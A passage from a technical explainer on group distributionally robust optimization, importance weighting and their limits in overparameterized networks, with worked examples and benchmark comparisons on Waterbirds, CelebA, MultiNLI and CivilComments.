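5. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight. The slope of the loss at 0.14 is 1/0.14, or 7.1. With a step size of 0.01 for the model, the probability rises by 0.01 × 0.55 × 7.1, from 0.14 to 0.18.

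In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and add momentum to the model's updates. The procedure takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both.

Every group's weight goes up when training draws it, even if the model handles the group well, so only a difference in losses shifts the balance. If the rare group's loss stayed 1.45 nats above the common group's over ten draws from each, its weight would grow to about 4.3 times the common group's, or 81 percent of the total. The best single probability for those weights is 0.75. At that probability the common group has the higher loss, so its share of the weight starts to recover. The model's probability can therefore swing back and forth around 0.5. The convergence proof covers the average of all the models visited during training, which smooths out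 these swings.

The exponential rule adjusts the weights gradually. An earlier Group DRO method focused on whichever group had the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it became unstable in some settings. If the step size η is too large, a few unrepresentative examples can change the weights sharply, and if it is too small, the weights respond slowly as the model's losses change.

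For convex losses, their proof bounds the remaining error by a constant multiple of m × √(log m / T), where m is the number of groups and T the number of steps. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many steps, and keeping the same guarantee with twice as many groups takes somewhat more than four times as many. Zhang and colleagues draw one example from every group at each step, which reduces the total number of examples needed by a factor of m. Soma and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

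Uniform sampling is slow because most of its draws go to groups with little weight. With 100 groups and nearly all the weight on one, it would pick that group about once in 100 draws and then have to take a step 100 times as large to compensate. Both teams have a method that draws groups in proportion to their current weights and uses an ordinary step. Training then rarely samples the groups with little weight, so it could be slow to raise a group's weight when its loss grows. The methods correct for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of drawing that group. A loss of 1 in a group with a 1 percent chance of being drawn counts as 100, so the estimate is right on average but very noisy. Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which introduces a little bias but greatly reduces the noise.

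Soma and colleagues tested two such methods on census records of 48,842 people, using a linear model to predict whether income was above $50,000 and six groups defined by race and sex. In runs of two million updates, both methods came closer to the lowest achievable worst-group loss than the method of Sagawa and colleagues did. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups. The choice of method probably matters much less for a benchmark with four groups.

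These guarantees assume a convex loss and a fresh example at every draw. Training a network on the 56 images of waterbirds on land meets neither condition, because the loss is not convex and the network has to see the same images many times. Cao and colleagues say that most DRO guarantees are limited to convex problems. Their result covers a single artificial neuron, which is a non-convex problem, and guarantees a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible, plus a small term.

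The final group weights can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case weights on two sources become unstable when the sources have very similar outcomes for the same inputs. A large weight may therefore not mean that the group is hard for the model, so a designer should also check the group's loss.

### Weighting the loss and resampling the data

A designer can make a group count more by multiplying its losses or by drawing its examples more often. In the example with two groups, multiplying the loss of each rare case by 19 has the same average effect on the model as drawing the rare group half the time. This is because a case's average effect depends on how often training draws it, multiplied by the weight on its loss.

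This product is easy to get wrong. The procedure of Sagawa and colleagues samples groups with equal probability and scales each step by the group's weight. If someone uses the same update but draws examples at random from the whole dataset, weights of 0.5 on each group become effective weights of 0.95 × 0.5 and 0.05 × 0.5. Their ratio is the same as in ERM, so the protection is lost. Dividing each group's weight by the group's frequency fixes this.

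Balanced batches also give much steadier updates than weighting does. With weighting, 36 percent of random batches of 20 cases contain no rare case, and the others usually contain one or two, whose gradients are multiplied by 19. A balanced batch contains ten rare and ten common cases, so half of the computation goes to rare cases, compared with 5 percent under weighting.

Resampling gives the network much more opportunity to memorize the rare group's images when that group is small. If training draws the four Waterbirds groups equally, the network sees each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times per pass of 4,795 draws, and each landbird on land about once every three passes. With weighting, the network sees every image once per pass, but each rare image produces a larger update.

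For their importance-weighting baseline, Sagawa and colleagues sampled each group with equal probability, because an earlier study had found this more effective than similar methods. The baseline did much better than ERM on both image datasets but failed on the sentence pairs, apparently because it emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the others. Group DRO reduces a group's weight once its loss is lower than the others', which fixed sampling rates can't do.

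### Weights that change the right answer

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the standard theory of importance weighting to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. It concerns covariate shift, where the mix of inputs differs between training and use but each input has the same outcome probabilities in both. If each example's weight is

w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in training),

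the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

These weights depend only on the input, so they don't change the best answer for any input. A model that can give every input its true probabilities will do so with or without them, like the model that could use the group. The weights matter when the model can't represent the true probabilities, because they determine which inputs it should get right at the expense of others. They also matter when training stops before the model reaches those probabilities. Kimura and Hino note that classical results showed a benefit mainly for parametric models, whose fixed form may not fit the truth. Later work found that weighting can also be necessary for more flexible models that can't represent the truth.

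Large weights make this training unstable when data are scarce. Shimodaira raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1, so that with a power of 0.5, a weight of 10 becomes 3.2. A later method caps the weights by dividing by a blend of the two frequencies. With an equal blend, a weight of 10 becomes 1.8 and no weight can exceed 2. Both methods reduce noise but add some bias towards the training mix.

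Weights that depend on the outcome change the best answer. Suppose that for some input the true probability of outcome y is t(y), and training multiplies the loss by w(y). The expected loss is −Σ w(y) t(y) log m(y), which is lowest when

m(y) = w(y) t(y) / Σ w(y) t(y).

If w is the same for every outcome, it cancels and the model gives the true probabilities. Otherwise, when there are two possible outcomes, the model's odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two weights.

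In the triage example from the previous section, urgent visits were 10 percent of the records. If the hospitals give the urgent and non-urgent classes equal total weight, each urgent visit counts nine times as much as a non-urgent one. A patient with a 10 percent chance of being urgent would get a score of 50 percent, and one with a 1 percent chance would get 8.3 percent. The scores still rank patients in the right order, and the hospitals could recover the true probabilities by dividing the odds by nine. That correction assumes training reached the optimum for the weighted loss.

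Groups defined by both the correct label and another feature have the same effect. In Waterbirds, giving every group equal weight makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. If a photograph with a land background is so blurred that the true chance of a waterbird is 10 percent, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is 87 percent. The distortion is small for clear photographs, where the answer is nearly certain, and matters most in doubtful cases, where someone would want a probability.

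CVaR distorts predicted probabilities because it weights cases by their loss, and the loss depends on the outcome. Suppose a model gives one probability for an event that happens 10 percent of the time, and training minimizes the average loss over the half of cases with the highest loss. At any answer below 50 percent, the cases in which the event happened have the highest loss, so they all fall in that half and make up 20 percent of it. The best answer is then 20 percent, twice the true rate. If training uses only the worst 20 percent of cases, the best answer is 50 percent. Chi-square DRO and tilted losses over individual examples have a similar effect because they also give more weight to surprising outcomes. Duchi and colleagues avoid this by letting the opponent choose weights only by input.

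The same formula explains why Group DRO gave 0.5 in the example where the model couldn't tell the groups apart. The weights depended on the group, which wasn't one of the model's inputs. The rare group supplies 32 percent of the events but only 0.6 percent of the non-events. A weight of 19 on cases from the rare group gives events an average weight of 6.8 and non-events 1.1, which turns odds of 14 to 86 into even odds. Predicting 0.5 minimizes the worst group's loss, but the event has a 14 percent chance of happening for someone who doesn't know the group. The model can give true probabilities only if its inputs include whatever determines the weights.

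Distorting the probabilities is sometimes correct. Kimura and Hino describe target shift, where outcomes become more or less common but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. If the odds of an illness will be nine times as high in use as in the training data, weighting its cases by nine gives the right probabilities for use. Weighting by outcome therefore implies an assumption about how common each outcome will be, even when the designer only wants the model to fit some outcomes better.

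### Groups with different amounts of noise

A model can have very different losses on two groups even if it predicts as well as possible for both. Suppose the common group's event rate is still 10 percent but the rare group's is now 50 percent. The lowest possible loss is then 0.69 nats on the rare group and 0.325 nats on the common group.

If the model must give both groups the same probability, Group DRO gives 0.5. This is optimal for the rare group but gives the common group an excess loss of 0.37 nats. The answer is 0.5 because the rare group is noisier and has the higher raw loss at every answer below 0.5. Minimizing the largest excess loss would be fairer. It gives 0.285, where both groups have an excess loss of about 0.10 nats.

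Raw loss causes a different problem if the model can predict differently for each group. The rare group's loss can't go below 0.69, so neither can the worst-group loss. The common group then has no effect on the objective as long as its loss stays below 0.69, which is true for any predicted probability between about 0.1 and 50 percent. The Group DRO objective is the same for all these models, so a designer who checked only the worst-group loss would not notice that the common group's probability was wrong. Minimizing the worst excess loss avoids this, because the excess is zero on both groups only if both probabilities are right.

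Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the largest value of

regret_g = loss_g − (lowest loss that any available model has on group g).

This equals the excess loss if one of the available models is the best possible predictor for the group. In their example, a model estimates the mean of two sources under squared loss and can only answer 0.3 or 0.6. One source always gives 0.1. The other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5, and even an answer of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25.

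| Answer | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the noisy source | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Ordinary DRO picks 0.6 because its largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant source by 0.21. Minimizing the largest regret picks 0.3.

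Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO makes a better choice than minimizing the largest regret. One model has losses of 0.5 on the first source and 0.9 on the second. Another has slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so it is much better overall. A third has losses of 0 and 1. Because the third model has zero loss on the first source, the other two both have their largest regret there. Minimizing the largest regret therefore picks the first model for its slightly lower loss on that source, whereas DRO picks the second. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best model for each source differs greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

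*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) calls the same objective minimax excess risk optimization and warns that Group DRO is especially sensitive to noise, since its groups may differ substantially. This applies to the triage classifier because arrival notes may not contain enough information to recognize some serious infections, however good the model is. Group DRO could then keep its weight on those infections long after the model had learned all it could from the notes, and give too little weight to a group where more training would help.

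Regret removes the noise only if the groups depend on inputs alone. Every example in a group such as waterbirds on land has the same correct label, so a model that always predicts "waterbird" has zero loss on that group. Subtracting the lowest possible loss therefore changes nothing, and the objective is the same as in Group DRO. Most of the benchmark groups so far also have only one label each, as do the hospitals' groups.

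Using regret also requires estimating the lowest possible loss for each group. Agarwal and Zhang do this by training a separate model for each candidate distribution, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions. For a small group the estimate may be far too low, because a flexible network trained only on a few dozen cases can memorize them and reach a loss near zero, even if the outcomes are mostly chance. Subtracting that estimate would then change the group's loss very little, and the noisiest group would dominate training again. It's safer to estimate the lowest loss on cases that the group's own model didn't train on, though that leaves even fewer cases for training.

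## Why weighting can have no effect in large neural networks

Weighting training examples changes a model only when the model must trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. A network with many more parameters than training examples rarely has to, because it can fit every training example almost perfectly, which is called interpolation.

Suppose a network's loss is at most 0.001 nats on every training example. Its average loss is then also at most 0.001 under any weights that average 1. The same holds for each group's average loss, and therefore for the Group DRO objective, which is the largest of these group averages. Log loss is never negative, so the network is within 0.001 of the optimum for ERM, importance weighting, CVaR and Group DRO. It could still get most new cases from a rare group wrong, and the objectives would not reflect these errors because they measure loss only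 on the training examples.

As the previous section showed, a model that can give each group its own probability learns the same probabilities whatever the group weights. An interpolating network can in effect fit each training example separately.

### How the effect of weights fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, favouring cats in some runs and dogs in others, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test images labelled as dogs rose with the weight on dogs. The differences later shrank, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights.

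The 17 differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual images, with an average of 82 percent giving a test image the same label. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, 78 percent agreed. The comparison slightly favors the weighted models because each of their labels was a majority vote of nine runs. Even so, a 256-fold weight seems to have changed the final classifier about as little as a new random seed did.

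The effect of the weights faded slowly, and the shares began to settle only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton found the same with BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, so the weights would still have an effect after the usual amount of training.

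Weighting also failed to correct class imbalance, one of its most common uses. Byrd and Lipton removed many of the images of one class and reduced the weight on the other class by the same factor, which should have restored the balance, but the networks still favored the class with more images. Vo (2025) repeated these experiments on a smaller scale in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and got similar results. With balanced data and weight ratios of up to 128 to 1, the share of images the networks classified as dogs was the same for every weighting by about epoch 230.

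Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at about step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

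They explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers trained on squared loss. In this network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the training labels. If each common class is R times as large as each rare one, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, which is 3.2 times for R = 10 and 10 times for R = 100. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size keep this ratio below 1.42 for any R. The network ends up with the same fit with or without weights, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning. The model doesn't cover performance on new data, although in the digit experiment accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier with weights.

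### Group DRO with and without regularization

Regularization is anything that limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO depended on regularization in their experiments on the bird images (Waterbirds), the celebrity portraits (CelebA) and the sentence pairs (MultiNLI). The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group of new cases.

| Dataset | Full training: ERM | Full training: Group DRO | Strong weight penalty: ERM | Strong weight penalty: Group DRO | Early stopping: ERM | Early stopping: Group DRO |
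|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | no gain | no gain | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, every model got at least 99 percent of the training examples right in every group. Group DRO then had little training error left to reduce, and it did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI.

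Waterbirds is an exception, because Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points there even though both models had perfect training accuracy. One possible reason is batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some effect in a network with batch normalization and lost it when they removed the normalization. Sagawa and colleagues used batch normalization in their Waterbirds network, but they also used it in their CelebA network, where Group DRO made no difference, so it can't be the whole explanation.

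A weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss to discourage large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Neither ERM nor Group DRO could then fit all the training data, and ERM fit the rare group poorly. On the worst Waterbirds group, ERM's training accuracy fell to 35.7 percent, and its accuracy on new images was lower than without the penalty. Group DRO's accuracy on that group was 97.5 percent in training and 84.6 percent on new images. The penalty forces the model to make some errors, and the objective determines which group they fall on. Adding a strong penalty while still using ERM is therefore likely to reduce accuracy on the rare group.

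Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of the penalty λ on MultiNLI, from 0.01 to 10, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty.

Early stopping helped on all three datasets. Training lasted one epoch instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than that of ERM stopped at the same point, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

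With the strong penalty, adding the adjustment C/√n_g to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7 to 87.8 percent. C = 2 gave the best balance on Waterbirds, while C = 4 favored the small groups so much that the model did worse on the large ones.

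In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 percent for ERM, 88.0 for sampling the groups equally and 91.4 for Group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9, and on MultiNLI they were 66.4, 64.8 and 77.7. They also tested Group DRO on CelebA with badly chosen groups, replacing sex with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant features such as eyeglasses. This made 64 groups, and accuracy on the worst of the original four was still 78.9 percent.

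### Why the final classifier ignores the weights

A classifier with two training examples is enough to show what happens. Suppose each input x is a single number, with a common example at −1 and a rare one at +1. The model computes a score a × x + b and predicts "rare" if the score is positive. An example's margin is its score in the direction of the right answer, which is a − b for the common example and a + b for the rare one. Let the loss be e^(−margin), which the log loss approaches as margins grow. If the rare example has a weight of w, the training loss is

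e^(−(a − b)) + w × e^(−(a + b)).

For any given a, the best b is (log w)/2, so the boundary between the two predictions is at x = −(log w)/(2a).

| Scale a | Boundary, weight 1 | Boundary, weight 16 | Boundary, weight 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 28 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The model classifies both training examples correctly in every cell of the table, so a larger a always lowers the loss, and training keeps increasing a. As a grows, the boundary moves back to the midpoint, whatever the weight. With a weight of 256, the model labels a new rare case at x = −0.15 correctly when a is 14 and incorrectly when a is 28.

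Weighting an example's loss by w has less effect as margins grow, because w × e^(−margin) equals e^(−(margin − log w)). A weight of 256 is the same as subtracting about 5.5 from the rare example's margin, which matters a lot when margins are around 4 but very little when they are in the hundreds.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that gradient descent converges to the same linear classifier for any weights between fixed limits, if a linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data. This holds for any number of inputs. The result is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the intuition that giving an example a weight of 3 is the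 same as including three copies of it, which doesn't change which example is nearest to the boundary.

The distance from the final boundary shrinks very slowly, like 1 over the logarithm of the number of steps. In the example, raising a from 14 to 28 would take about a million times as many steps. The effect of the weights faded much sooner in the network experiments, so the theory explains the direction of the change better than its timing. Xu and colleagues show that weights still affect the speed of convergence, and that extra weight on examples near the boundary makes it faster.

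The weights do matter when no boundary separates the classes. The model must then make some errors, and the weights determine the solution for the part of the data that overlaps. Vo saw both cases on two interlocking crescents of points. A linear classifier couldn't separate them, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated them perfectly and ended with about the same boundary for every weighting.

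This also explains which kinds of regularization help. A strong weight penalty or early stopping keeps the parameters from growing, which in the example would hold a near 4 and the boundary near −0.69. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that a weight penalty restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not.

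### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights doesn't apply to it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyze any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes Group DRO and their earlier method, DORO.

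The simplest case that Zhai and colleagues analyze is a linear model trained on squared loss, with more parameters than the n training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights affect only the size of these multiples, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus a combination of the n inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the examples. Any method that reaches zero training loss therefore ends with the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same model.

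The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference between weighted training and ERM vanishes as the width grows. Regularization makes a difference only if it is strong enough to raise the training loss. If the regularized model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most a constant times √ε. In the test with six images, the three methods produced the same model with a penalty of 0.1 but not with a penalty of 10.

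The theorem for wide networks makes three strong assumptions. The network must be so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model, training must go on indefinitely, and every example's weight must settle at a value above zero. CVaR may not satisfy the third assumption, because it gives most examples no weight at any given moment. Networks of ordinary size can learn new features during training, so they can differ more from networks trained with ERM than the theorem allows.

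### Changing the loss instead of the weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the shape of the loss. The log loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, which is why a weight amounts to a fixed shift in the margin. They propose a loss that falls more slowly for large margins, in proportion to

1 / (margin)^α,

up to a constant shift. Here a weight of w is the same as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and dividing has the same relative effect at any size. In the example with two points, α = 1 and a weight of 16 put the boundary at −0.6 when a is 4, and it stays there when a is 14 or 28.

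They prove that, for linear classifiers, the final boundary under this loss depends on the weights. They also study data with two clusters of points and far more dimensions than examples, where the training set has τ common examples for every rare one and the test set has equal numbers from each cluster. If the weight on rare examples is about τ³, the test error goes to zero as the training set grows. For an imbalance of 10 to 1, that weight is 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one in eight.

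Training neural networks with their loss gave test accuracy up to 9 points higher than training with the weighted log loss, on CelebA and on a set of photographs with classes of unequal size. Their loss was about as good as well-tuned rival methods, and sometimes better. However, the model's scores are no longer log odds, so a user who needs probabilities would have to convert them.

Other methods adjust the model's scores by group. Wang and colleagues note that adding a constant to a score works like a weight under the log loss, so it has no lasting effect without regularization. Dividing the score by a different number for each class does change the final classifier, but they note there is little guidance on choosing the numbers.

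### When weights keep their effect

Weighting matters as long as the training loss can't reach zero. A small model often can't fit every training example, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

Chance outcomes can also keep the training loss above zero. If 1,000 patients have identical arrival notes and 10 percent of them turn out to be urgent, no model can have an average log loss below 0.325 nats on them. But if all the notes are different, a large network can memorize each patient's outcome, including those due to chance. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5 percent of the training labels in each class. Their network fitted the flipped labels, and the weights still had little effect. Noise therefore preserves the weights' effect only if the model can't tell the noisy cases apart or doesn't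 train long enough to memorize them.

A model that sees each example about once has little chance to memorize anything. Its loss on each example is measured before it learns from that example, so the average is a fair estimate of its loss on new cases. The weights then affect how much the model learns about each group. Sagawa and colleagues mention that trade-offs between losses arise naturally when networks learn to generate text, where several next words are usually possible.

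Oversampling a rare group can bring the problem back for that group alone. In the triage example, suppose training draws equally from the five protected groups. In 200,000 draws, the network would see each of the 400 heart attack notes about 100 times. It could memorize those notes while its loss on other patients was still well above zero. Group DRO would then give the heart attack group little further weight because its training loss would be low, although the network might still give the wrong answer for new patients with the same condition.

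### Checking a training run

A designer can find out whether the weights still matter by plotting a few curves.

- **Training loss for each group, without weights and on a logarithmic scale.** If it is near zero for every group, no weighting can change much. Training accuracy is a weaker sign, because the effect of weights can outlast perfect accuracy by many epochs.
- **Loss and accuracy on held-out cases for each group, for the weighted run and for an ERM run with the same settings.** If the weights have stopped working, the two runs will differ early on and then come together. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how large a difference could be chance.
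- **The group weights in Group DRO.** With a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 0.001, a group needs 10,000 draws to multiply its unnormalized weight by 2.7. Flat weights and losses near zero mean that the method has stopped working. Flat weights and larger, equal losses are what it should produce when the groups tie.

If the curves show that the weights have stopped working, the remedies below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

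1. Save the model regularly and use the version with the best worst-group result on held-out data. This costs nothing extra if held-out group labels exist, but the choice will be noisy if the rare group has only a few held-out cases. If the model has to give good probabilities, the designer should choose by log loss, which can get worse on new cases while accuracy is still improving.
2. Increase the weight penalty, perhaps tenfold at a time, until the training loss stays clearly above zero. Use Group DRO or weights at the same time, since the penalty alone can hurt the rare group. If a strong penalty brings no gain, as on MultiNLI, go back to early stopping.
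3. Add the group adjustment and try several values of C. Stop increasing C when the larger groups start to lose accuracy on held-out cases.
4. Change the data by removing some common examples or adding rare ones. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions even when weighting didn't. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data is a related option that the next section covers.
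5. Switch to a loss like that of Wang and colleagues, and tune the weights again from the start, because the best ones may be much larger than the usual importance weights.

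## Results on image and text classification benchmarks

By 2019, Group DRO with regularization correctly classified about 90 percent of the hardest group of bird images, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary training. But it needed careful tuning and a group label for every training example. Researchers have since tried to match its accuracy with fewer group labels and less computation, mostly on four datasets: Waterbirds (bird images), CelebA (celebrity portraits), MultiNLI (sentence pairs) and CivilComments (online comments). The usual version of CivilComments comes from WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts.

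### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do without group labels on the training set. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. List every training example that this model gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set in which each listed example appears several times and every other example appears once.
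4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

The length of the first training run strongly affects the final model, since a fully trained network makes no mistakes to list. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse when that run was much shorter or longer.

In the Waterbirds experiment, the list of images the first model misclassified included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 87.5 percent. These made up 19.1 percent of the list, so it had about 260 images. Slightly more than half of the list were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model missed these because only 23 percent of the training images show waterbirds.

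Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0 percent. The method therefore seems to depend on giving the groups roughly the right weights, and much less on which images within a group get them.

This also helps explain why the method did much better than CVaR training, which also gives more weight to high-loss examples. CVaR picks its examples again at every step. On Waterbirds, its picks sometimes included only 20 percent of the waterbirds on land, and the share changed throughout training. When Liu and colleagues updated their own list every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1 percent, compared with 88.6 percent when they updated it every 50 epochs.

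Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75 percent of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. It closed 95 percent on CivilComments but only about half on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower than ERM's on every dataset, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6 to 88.0 percent.

### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether these methods beat much simpler ones. They tested four.

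- **Class sampling** draws examples so that every class is equally common in the training batches.
- **Group sampling** does the same for groups.
- **Class subsampling** deletes random examples once, before training, until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- **Group subsampling** does the same for groups.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent from both teams. The four balancing methods and the second set of results for ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO come from Idrissi and colleagues.

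| Team | Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| | CVaR | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| | Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
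| | Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| | Class sampling | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| | Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| | Group sampling | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| | Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| | Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The two teams' results differ most for ERM. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.2 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 79.7 percent in Idrissi and colleagues', which reduces Group DRO's advantage from 42 points to 7. Both teams chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and ran each combination five times, so a more thorough search may account for much of the difference. Some of the apparent benefit of robust objectives in earlier comparisons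 probably came from a poorly tuned baseline.

Just Train Twice also lost most of its lead in the second comparison. Its average over the four datasets was 74.1 percent, against 73.5 for ERM and 76.2 for class sampling, which has no extra settings to tune. On CelebA, its score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs.

On Waterbirds, group subsampling had the highest score in the second comparison even though it keeps only 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of 4,795. This result probably depends on the network having already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each epoch of subsampling took 5 minutes on average, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast, less sensitive to regularization, and stable over long training runs. Group sampling keeps all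 the images but needs early stopping, for the reasons in the previous section.

Group DRO had a clear lead only on MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words are a useful shortcut for only a small share of the sentence pairs. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2 percent and Group DRO averaged 81.3 percent.

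On CivilComments, class sampling scored only 2.4 points below Group DRO, so a designer can get most of the gain without group labels in training. The benchmark measures accuracy on 16 overlapping groups, but both teams trained Group DRO on four, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities. Liu and colleagues explain that Group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups. Its score may therefore understate what it could do with better-matched groups.

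### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the features computed by earlier layers. A network could therefore compute good features of the bird and still misclassify waterbirds on land because its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this often happens.

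The table gives the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks trained on several versions of Waterbirds and tested on both ordinary images and images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird type | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird type 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird type | 38.4% | 94.0% |

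The last network had never trained on images of waterbirds on land, but it could recognize the birds almost as well as the other networks with the background removed.

These networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which might explain why they recognized birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, that determined the correct label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks used only the digit and got every image with mismatched halves wrong. But a simple classifier trained on the networks' features could still tell coats from dresses accurately. The classifier did less well when the bottom half was a car or a truck and the digit always matched the label. The digit was then a very easy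 rule that was right for every training image, so training did little to teach the network the harder one.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps.

1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

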